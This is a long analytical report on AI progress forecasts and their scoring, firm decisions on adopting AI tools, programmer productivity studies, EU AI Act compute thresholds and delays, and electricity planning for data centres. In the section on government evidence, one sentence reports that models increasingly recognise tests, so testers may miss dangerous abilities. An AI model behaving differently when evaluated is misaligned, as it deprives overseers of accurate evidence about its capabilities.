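Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. Accuracy on these short-term forecasts therefore can't settle which group is right about the coming decade. The two groups may agree on how fast scores will rise but disagree about how much high scores indicate about progress toward human-level machines.

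A record of hits and misses is harder to interpret when forecasters give no probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if the predictions were bold but poor if they were safe. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is easier to interpret because it gives probabilities. In each of five fields, such as mathematics and video, it gives AI an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of 2026 and a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, though ten predictions are too few to show whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky.

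### Scenarios and long-range models

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development and becoming superhuman during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress up to the end of 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading developer would be three to nine months ahead, but the actual lead was two months at most. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion a year when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

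AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the group's grade to between 70% and 90%. The new grade isn't fully comparable with the earlier one, because the group had by then dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had counted against it.

Measuring progress as a percentage of the predicted pace can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose a scenario has the time horizon doubling every three months, but the actual doubling time is four months. Progress is at 75% of the predicted pace, but after two years the horizon has grown 64-fold instead of 256-fold.

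Something similar may have happened to the group's forecast of the horizon at 80% reliability. At the end of 2025, METR's measurements were almost exactly on the central path that the group's model gave for an *AI 2027* world. That path rises to three working weeks, or about 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam's comparison of benchmark estimates with real work implies a benchmark horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's models this autumn. His figure is rough because it is converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about 13 for the path to be right.

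In the scenario, the leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's revenue has passed that level, at $68 billion a year, but its listing valued it at $1.1–1.5 trillion, about half the valuation in the scenario.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges that investment has exceeded his projections, and that he was wrong to expect open-weight models to fade, since the best of them were only three to six months behind. It also finds that AI revenue was well short of the $100 billion a year he had sketched. If that figure means the leading developers' combined revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI passed it a few months after the scorecard appeared. Other readers dispute the verdict on open models,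 and the scorecard's author chose both the evidence and the grades.

#### An error in one input

The Biological Anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020, has the longest record. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how quickly developers would reach that amount. Her median date for human-level AI was in the 2050s. Nobody can score that date yet, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later data.

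Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, which is impressive because she made them before the present buildout. Her forecast of algorithmic progress was not close. She expected it to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later estimated the yearly gain at 200%, a tripling. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, an older problem on which researchers had already made most of the easy improvements. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on the others.

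This error had a large effect because it compounded. In her model, reaching human-level AI required roughly a trillion times the effective compute of 2020. Her figures and those of a 2023 update imply growth of 3.6-fold a year, which would take almost 22 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress raises the growth to about 8.3-fold a year and cuts the time to 13 years. Correcting the other inputs as well raises it to 10.7-fold and cuts the time only slightly further, to just under 12 years.

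Cotra had tested how her results changed with different inputs, but still put less than a 10% probability on dates as early as many forecasters now expect. A likely reason, according to Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is that her model used fixed numbers for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, when it should have used ranges that could change over time.

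### Extrapolating the time horizon

On January 14, 2026, Cotra made a forecast that can nearly be scored against METR's data. She expected the best model's time horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it being above 15 hours and an 80% chance of it being below 40. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her estimate above that because growth might have sped up.

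Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. In November Kinniment and colleagues put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, very close to her original forecast. The revised forecast looks much too high, because getting from 27 hours to 100 takes almost two doublings, or nearly seven months even at METR's latest rate.

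The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and developers have stronger models that the public can't use. Cotra also doubted that METR would be able to measure such long horizons by the end of the year. Still, she changed her forecast by a factor of four because of one model, whose horizon was very uncertain.

*METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted early in the year that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of developers' compute, but growth did not slow in 2026.

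Statistical intervals give little protection against changes like these. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original doubling time as 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223 days, but METR's latest estimate is about 110 days. The interval measured uncertainty about the average past rate and could not account for a change in that rate.

#### What a small difference in the rate does

A horizon that starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months reaches

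*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

after *t* months. Starting from METR's 27 hours, the choice of doubling time gives these results:

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's November estimate) | 86 hours | 270 hours | 2,740 hours |
| 5 months (growth since GPT-5) | 62 hours | 140 hours | 750 hours |
| 7 months (trend from 2019 to 2025) | 49 hours | 89 hours | 290 hours |

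The fastest and slowest forecasts differ by less than a factor of two after six months, but the ratio between them then doubles roughly every seven and a half months. After two years, the fastest forecast reaches about 16 months of full-time work and the slowest reaches less than two months. All three rates come from real data, and a planner has no sure way to choose between them.

An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time, which makes forecast dates more wrong the further ahead someone plans. If the starting point should be 12 hours instead of 27, an error of the size that ErnestScribbler found possible, every milestone on the fastest path arrives about four months later.

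Time horizons also become harder to interpret as they grow, because METR has few tasks that take people weeks. Cotra adds that a long project is often a collection of shorter ones that several people can do in parallel. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing them up, in which case its horizon would jump, but dividing them well might itself be the hard part.

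### Expert panels and distant dates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026 it asked them when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

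Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts considered 80% likely. Their median date under that assumption was 2050, which implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by then. They also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 under the same assumption, or about 20% overall.

The panel expected slower short-term progress than occurred. The median expert expected the horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. Experts expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, but even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, as it used to, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight by early 2027.

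The 2050 forecast is not necessarily as out of date, because the questions are very different. To meet the panel's definition, an AI system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful tasks. It can't cost more than five times as much as the people, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists. METR's tasks, which are mostly software, cover only a small part of that work.

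The word "every" makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose there are 200 such occupations, and by some date AI has a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each. If the chances were independent, the probability of success in all 200 would be only 13%. The true figure would be higher, because the same models would do all the jobs and so the chances aren't independent. Even so, a single occupation in which AI fell short could delay the date by years while benchmark scores kept rising.

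Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that one question had asked the expert panel to predict its own later verdict, which isn't the same as estimating the probability of an event, and the institute revised its report. The AGI question also depends on a future verdict of the panel, so an expert who thinks colleagues will be slow to admit that AGI exists should give a later date.

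#### Forecasters who changed their minds

Other experts expect far more by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, which makes it possible to follow how its dates have moved:

- In December 2025 its new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).
- By April 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, as *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports.
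- In August he gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would exist before 2029.
- In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that such a system would probably arrive in 2027.

A company that had built a five-year plan around this group's median date would have had to rewrite it several times in a year. People should still change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and METR's report surprised other specialists too. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by 15–30% this year. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's estimates imply that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by about 70%.

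The group's method helps explain why the dates move so much. In August the group began to rely mainly on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus 1) would double every five months, and that coding would be fully automated when uplift reached 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. It would take 33 months if engineers are only 1.2 times as fast, and 13 months if they are four times as fast, which was the average estimate by Anthropic's staff in April. Uncertainty about current uplift alone therefore moves the date by almost two years.

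Kokotajlo was reassured that two other methods, based on revenue and on the time horizon, gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced the choices. Agreement between forecasters has a similar weakness. Mother Jones describes the people who forecast these risks as a small world, and many of them revised their dates in response to the same METR report.

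The panel's date of 2050 and the group's date of 2027 conflict less than they seem to, because the group's milestone covers only AI research and its forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The panel also answered six months before METR's report. Even so, many of the panel's experts would presumably disagree that automated AI research is a year away.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below half. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the decisive events come later. This seems the most useful way to handle a disagreement that nobody can settle in advance.

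### What a planner can use

Forecasts are most reliable when customers have already placed orders. Dell, for example, had $95 billion of unfilled orders for AI servers at the end of July 2026, almost six times what it had sold in the previous quarter. Such orders give a fair idea of how much hardware will arrive over the next year, though deliveries can run late, as they did at Microsoft.

Longer-range forecasts are more useful when they include their conditions. Given the forecast "The horizon will reach 290 hours in two years if it doubles every seven months," a planner knows to track the doubling time and can check over the next two or three releases whether it still holds. Ranges also help. A planner could have relied on Cotra's original range of 15 to 40 hours all year, whereas her revised figure would have led them to prepare for models that did not arrive.

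None of the methods described here can predict when a breakthrough will happen. OpenAI's researchers had the loss curve for their models but could not tell when those models would start solving open mathematical problems.

Turning points in funding are just as hard to predict. Goldman Sachs' economists watch early indicators, including the rental price of chips and imports of chipmaking equipment into Taiwan and South Korea. In August all of the indicators were near their highest levels since 2022, which suggested that investment would stay strong for the next few months. But AI investment has not had a serious downturn since 2022, so nobody knows how much warning the indicators would give of one.

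Test scores are also a poor basis for forecasting economic effects. In 2025 the best SWE-bench score was lower than forecast, but the revenue of companies whose models write software was almost twice the forecast. A forecaster who knew every benchmark result in advance would still have needed separate evidence about what customers would buy.

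## Evidence from firms: deciding while the tools change

A firm that buys an AI system has to guess how long it will stay worth using. Suppose a system costs $1 million to adopt, mostly to connect it to the firm's data and train staff, and then saves $600,000 a year. The firm breaks even after 20 months. If the system lasts three years, the firm gains $800,000. If a better one replaces it after 18 months, the savings come to only $900,000 and the firm loses $100,000.

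An old system still works when a better one appears, so many firms could keep theirs longer. The savings from an old system end early if the vendor withdraws the model, or if rivals with better tools cut prices and the firm has to match them.

### Buying, waiting and renting

The firm could wait six months to find out whether the system will last. If it will, the firm buys it then and gains $500,000 from the remaining two and a half years. If it won't, the firm buys nothing. Let *p* be the probability that a better system arrives after 18 months. The expected gain from buying now is

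$800,000 − *p* × $900,000,

and the expected gain from waiting is

(1 − *p*) × $500,000.

Waiting is better only if *p* is above 75%, because the firm gives up $300,000 of savings in the good case to avoid a $100,000 loss in the bad one. If rivals win customers worth $100,000 from the firm in those six months, waiting never pays in this example. A larger upfront cost favors waiting. At $1.5 million, with no customers lost to rivals, waiting is better whenever *p* is above a third.

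The firm could also limit the loss by renting the system, which the vendor might offer for $400,000 a year with no upfront cost and no minimum term. Or it could spend an extra $100,000 at the start so that it can later replace the model for another $100,000 without rebuilding everything around it.

| | System lasts three years | Better system after 18 months | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
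| Buy now | +$800,000 | −$100,000 | +$350,000 |
| Wait six months | +$500,000 | $0 | +$250,000 |
| Rent | +$600,000 | +$300,000 | +$450,000 |
| Buy with a replaceable model | +$700,000 | +$600,000 | +$650,000 |

The table makes renting look better than it is, since a firm that rents still has to connect the system and train its staff. But the replaceable model is better than the ordinary purchase once *p* exceeds 12.5%, so the extra work of making the model replaceable can be worthwhile even for a firm that isn't very worried about new models.

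Most firms already rent their AI tools. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 finance executives around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at firms with fewer than 500 employees and 54% at larger ones. The median small firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $300,000. Choosing the wrong tool does little damage at that scale. The $1 million example applies mainly to the roughly 30% of large firms that planned to spend more than that in 2026.

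The expense-management company Ramp found that more businesses than ever regularly switch between model providers, according to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*. AI developers have signed multi-year compute contracts, so they would presumably prefer long commitments from their customers. But open-weight models trail the best public ones by only a few months, so a customer that commits to one model for three years may soon be paying too much.

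### Why faster progress can be a reason to delay

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) adds another choice, the pilot. A pilot in this model is a limited trial that saves no money but teaches the firm how to use AI. The firm then sees how far AI has progressed and decides whether to deploy it fully.

A firm that deploys at once benefits from only part of the later progress. If the usefulness of the best available AI rises from *m*₀ to *M*, the installed system performs as if it had risen to

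*m*₀ + *ρ*(*M* − *m*₀),

where *ρ* is the share of the improvement that the system can absorb without a new round of spending. A system built around one model has a low *ρ*, and one with a replaceable model has a high *ρ*.

In Tewari's main numerical example, if the firm expects AI to become 1.8 times as useful, full deployment is the best choice when *ρ* is at least 48%. If it expects AI to become 2.4 times as useful, the threshold rises to 73%. Faster expected progress makes the pilot's lessons more valuable and means a rigid system will miss more of the improvement. Greater uncertainty about progress also favours pilots and waiting, because the firm can still decline to deploy if AI disappoints.

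A pilot is worth its cost only if the lessons still apply after the AI model changes. Knowing which data the firm can lawfully use, or how to tell good output from bad, should remain useful with any model, but knowing one product's interface won't. Tewari's model uses illustrative numbers and treats replaceability as free, although it usually adds cost and complexity. Tewari also works for a venture firm that invests in AI and business software.

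### Bills that exceed budgets

Renting AI by usage protects a firm from owning an outdated system but makes its costs hard to predict. Finance departments could forecast the cost of annual licences from the number of employees. *Token Shock Hits Silicon Valley’s Biggest Spenders* (PYMNTS, 2026) explains that charges per token depend instead on how much employees and their agents do. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by April, spending about three times as fast as planned. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the company couldn't yet link its use of AI to more useful features for customers.

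*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI spending at a mid-sized software company that set no limits on AI use. Spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. For 500 developers, that would be an increase from about $250,000 to $5.1 million a year. Developers' output rose to only about 1.7 times its earlier level, so the AI cost per code change rose more than tenfold. Even so, $856 a month is a small part of what a developer costs.

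Many companies can't follow their AI spending closely enough to stop an overrun early. In a KPMG survey, only 26% said they had full visibility into their AI spending, according to The Decoder's *Most companies are flying blind on AI spending*. Another 22% had no visibility or found out what they had used when the bill arrived.

Financial Express' *AI for everything until the hefty bill comes* reports that a Gartner analyst expects usage-priced coding tools to cause significant budget overruns at 80% of enterprises by 2027. Ramp's recent data make that less certain, because businesses' spending on AI has slowed while their token use has kept growing. Ramp's economist attributes this mostly to price competition between the large developers. A firm that cut its AI plans after one bad quarter may have reacted to prices that no longer apply.

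Some firms have dropped tools within months. Microsoft gave thousands of its employees access to Claude Code and began cancelling most of the licences about six months later, according to PYMNTS. It moved the engineers to a coding tool from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so cost may not have been its only motive.

It is harder to say how many AI projects fail altogether. In 2025, an MIT team reported that 95% of companies got no return on generative AI. The Belfer Center points out that this widely repeated figure rests largely on survey data. Also, a company that has seen no return so far hasn't necessarily abandoned its project.

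### Hiring plans and what surveys measure

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Few had seen AI affect productivity so far, but on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. British executives who foresaw cuts expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

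Firms' expectations changed quickly. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years, and by the end of the year they expected a 1.4% reduction. Expectations also differed by firm size. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, large firms expected AI to cut their workforce by 0.7% in 2026, while small firms expected slight growth.

Both research teams took care over whom they surveyed. Yotzov and colleagues used panels of unpaid members, because impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents when paid online surveys target a narrow group such as executives. Most of Baslandze and colleagues' answers came from an established panel of finance executives, and the rest came from members of professional and alumni networks, according to The CFO Survey's *CFO Survey AI Dashboard*. But readers can't tell from the number of answers how many executives declined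 to take part, or whether those who answered were more interested in AI than those who didn't.

Survey wording has a large effect on estimates of how many firms use AI. Yotzov and colleagues estimate that 78% of American firms use it, while a US Census Bureau survey from about the same time, described in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, puts the share at 18%. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies to tick, including robotics and image creation, while the Census Bureau asked about AI in business functions. Large firms use AI more, so weighting the Census figure by employment raises it to 32%, still less than half of 78%.

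The average expected productivity gain also depends on the value the researchers had to choose for the answer "more than 5%", which about 12% of firms ticked. They used 7.5%. If those firms really expected 15%, the average would be 2.3% instead of 1.4%.

Executives also cannot easily separate AI's effect from everything else that happened to their firm. Baslandze and colleagues found that the productivity gains executives perceived were larger than those implied by their answers about revenue and employment. The researchers think revenue will probably catch up, but the executives may have overestimated how much AI helped.

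Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. In late 2025 a little over 20% of American businesses expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were, according to TechInformed. In 2023 they expected the share of users to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. But a firm's own decision to subscribe is fairly easy to predict. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries.

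### Two studies of programmers

AI has improved fastest at programming, so programming should show what firms gain from better models. He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their monthly merged pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

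AI may not have caused the whole increase, so the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. For the 564 developers with enough data, the estimated gain was about 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. Other statistical methods put the average gain after adoption between 14% and 42%. Most companies would probably gain less, because this one paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

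People couldn't review code as fast as AI helped to write it. The company's number of pull requests tripled, but its number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring about sudden failures, but the code could still be slowly becoming harder to maintain.

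Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the process, at more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents) increased their output by these factors:

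| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review changes and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. As an illustration, suppose final output depends equally on code *c* and human effort *h*, both starting at 1:

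output = (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both inputs doubles output.

Demirer and colleagues studied four online marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in three of them and changed little in the fourth, but people's total use of new apps during the apps' first three months didn't rise in any of them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, which may be where much of the benefit lies.

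A firm that plans from capability scores could therefore make an expensive mistake. Suppose it has 100 developers, reads that AI raises coding activity by 180%, and concludes that 36 developers can do the same work. If releases per developer rise by only 30%, those 36 will produce less than half as many releases as before, and the firm would have needed to keep 77 to maintain its output. The time horizon is an even worse guide to staffing. The best model's horizon grew roughly 12-fold between March 2025 and February 2026, while the output of the developers in He and colleagues' study about doubled over a similar period.

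### Did AI tools bring down software shares?

At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to particular industries. Software shares then fell. *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) and *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) both attribute the fall to these plug-ins. Investors feared that customers would use Claude instead of the software they paid for.

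The plug-ins probably triggered much of the selling, but they can't account for the whole trillion-dollar loss. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) counts that loss from January 28, two days before the plug-ins came out. Isolating their effect would require comparing software shares with the rest of the market around the release and allowing for other news. The shares partly recovered in late February when Anthropic formed partnerships with some of the same software companies, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. Investors were evidently responding to news about Anthropic, but within a month they changed their view of whether it would replace software companies or supply them.

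A fall in share prices also doesn't show that any customer left. Application startups face the same danger with less cash to survive it. The developer whose model they use can add a similar feature to its own product. Startups have no public share price, so outsiders may notice the damage only when one closes or is sold.

Bond prices give more systematic evidence of how investors view AI's effect on firms. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI had to pay lenders more. Their borrowing costs rose by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, or about $800,000 a year on $1 billion of debt. The same firms' share prices also rose. Shareholders gain if a firm reorganises successfully around AI, but lenders receive only the agreed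 interest and share the losses if it fails.

### Slow firms or fast models

Perhaps the main difficulty is that organisations change slowly, and better models merely make this more obvious. Results from He and colleagues support this view. Output hardly changed when the company announced its target, and developers needed about nine months with the tools to double their output. Similarly, computers raised productivity between the 1970s and 1990s only after firms had reorganised work around them.

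But the models were improving during the same months. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from that of practice but couldn't. When they tested an invented release date, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, executives whose firms hadn't invested in AI most often blamed this on untrained staff, immature technology, uncertain capabilities and concerns about privacy.

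Fast-changing tools are more expensive when firms are slow to learn them. Suppose the $1 million system takes ten months to reach its full savings, rising steadily from zero. The firm then misses out on $250,000 of savings over those months. It still gains $550,000 if the system lasts three years, but if the system lasts only 18 months, the firm's loss grows from $100,000 to $350,000.

The firm avoids part of that loss if its staff can apply what they learned from one tool to the next. Developers at He and colleagues' company used the coding tool Cursor from at least February 2025, and the company dropped it a year later. By then most of the developers had moved to Claude Code, and their output continued to rise.

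## Evidence from governments: rules, power grids and public decisions

A government that passes a bad law or approves an unnecessary power station may be stuck with it for decades, whereas a company that picks the wrong AI tool can usually replace it within a year or two. People who had no say in the government's decision also help pay for it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts before it understands the risks of AI may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, AI may harm people in the meantime.

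### Why the evidence comes late

Developers can't reliably predict what a model will do before they train it, and tests before release reveal only part of its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models then made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Harms like these appear only once people use a model. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so testers may miss a dangerous ability.

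Much of the evidence that exists stays inside companies. They disclose little about their training data, and outsiders often can't use their strongest models. An independent team would need hundreds of millions of dollars to repeat a developer's work, and the cost of training a leading model has been rising about 3.5-fold a year. Competition also discourages developers from delaying a release to run more tests.

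Legislation takes years, while the best models improve from month to month. The *International AI Safety Report* went out of date quickly. In February 2026 it stated that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take people about half an hour. Three months later, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 3.1 hours.

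The dilemma is less severe for harms that people can already observe. For example, governments have good evidence about AI-generated sexual images, but much less about how future models might help someone trying to build a weapon.

### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to ai-act-law.eu's *AI Act*. Lawmakers settled on this number in 2023, when it covered very few models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that year, used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times the threshold.

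If training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is

ln 10 ÷ ln *g* years.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a growth rate of four to five times a year. A tenfold increase takes 20 months at fourfold growth and 17 months at fivefold growth. If the largest training runs have kept to this pace since Grok-3, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be about 600 to 900 times the threshold. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would offset less than two years of growth.

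By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that might be. It had to estimate many of the figures from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528.

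Better methods cause the opposite problem, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that requirement falls to a third each year, a developer could match GPT-4 with fewer than 10^25 operations about eight months after its release. The threshold covers more models every year, but a model as capable as those that worried lawmakers in 2023 can fall outside it. Reasoning models further weaken the link between training compute and capability, because they gain much of their ability from compute used while answering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the threshold may miss this source of capability unless regulators stretch the Act's definition of training compute quite far.

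If the threshold is meant to pick out the few most advanced models, it should rise with them. Kumar and Manning calculate that a threshold tied to the largest training run so far would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, few enough for a small office to examine. If models instead become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the list of regulated models should grow, because more developers are reaching that level. Regulators would then need more staff, and the threshold should fall as methods improve.

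France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Bengio also supported revising it. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it hadn't committed to doing so by April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Even this quicker procedure gives the European Parliament and the member states' governments three months to object, or six if either asks for more time, and training compute that grows four- to fivefold a year at least doubles in six months.

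### The duties the EU postponed

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The EU did postpone its rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in critical infrastructure or to decide who gets a place in education, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machines. The final dates are in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law:

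| Rule | Original date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | none | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
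| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

According to the law, the delay happened because the technical standards for how companies should comply were late, as were the national authorities that would check them, not because AI was progressing rapidly. During the 16-month delay for the listed uses, the time horizon of the best models would grow about fivefold if it doubled every seven months, and about 22-fold at METR's latest rate. The standards may therefore describe systems that companies have already replaced.

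Companies learned the outcome late. The EU published the amendment on July 24, 2026, nine days before the original deadline (Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*), and it took effect on July 27 (Cooley, 2026).

Most high-risk systems already on sale when the rules begin are exempt until their makers change the design significantly. Nobody has yet defined "significant", which Lexgo (2026) warns could cause a lot of legal uncertainty. Suppose a company sells software that ranks university applicants and replaces the underlying model every six months. The exemption would end within six months if each replacement counted as a significant change, but if none did, the company could keep selling the product under the exemption for years after every part of it had changed.

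### Planning electricity for data centres that may not come

Grid operators face the same dilemma when they plan power stations and transmission lines. If they build too little, electricity becomes scarce and new data centres wait for connections, but if they build too much, somebody has to pay for idle equipment.

Planners can forecast electricity demand from homes and ordinary businesses using population, weather and economic growth. Those factors are little help in predicting demand from data centres, so planners start with the connection requests that developers send to utilities and subtract the projects they expect to fail.

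A developer looking for one site often applies in several places and builds wherever it can get power first. If it needs 500 megawatts and applies to four utilities, its requests add up to 2,000 megawatts. Even if every utility assumes that half the power requested will never be needed, their forecasts together include 1,000 megawatts, twice the real demand. Duplicates are hard to find because developers keep their searches confidential. Some applicants have no customer and hope to sell a site once it has a grid connection.

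In 2022 American planners expected peak electricity demand to grow by about 23 gigawatts over the next five years. Two years later their five-year forecast was about 128 gigawatts of growth, according to the consultancy Grid Strategies. New factories accounted for part of the increase, but the revision was still larger than the one financial analysts made to their estimates of any hyperscaler's spending in 2027.

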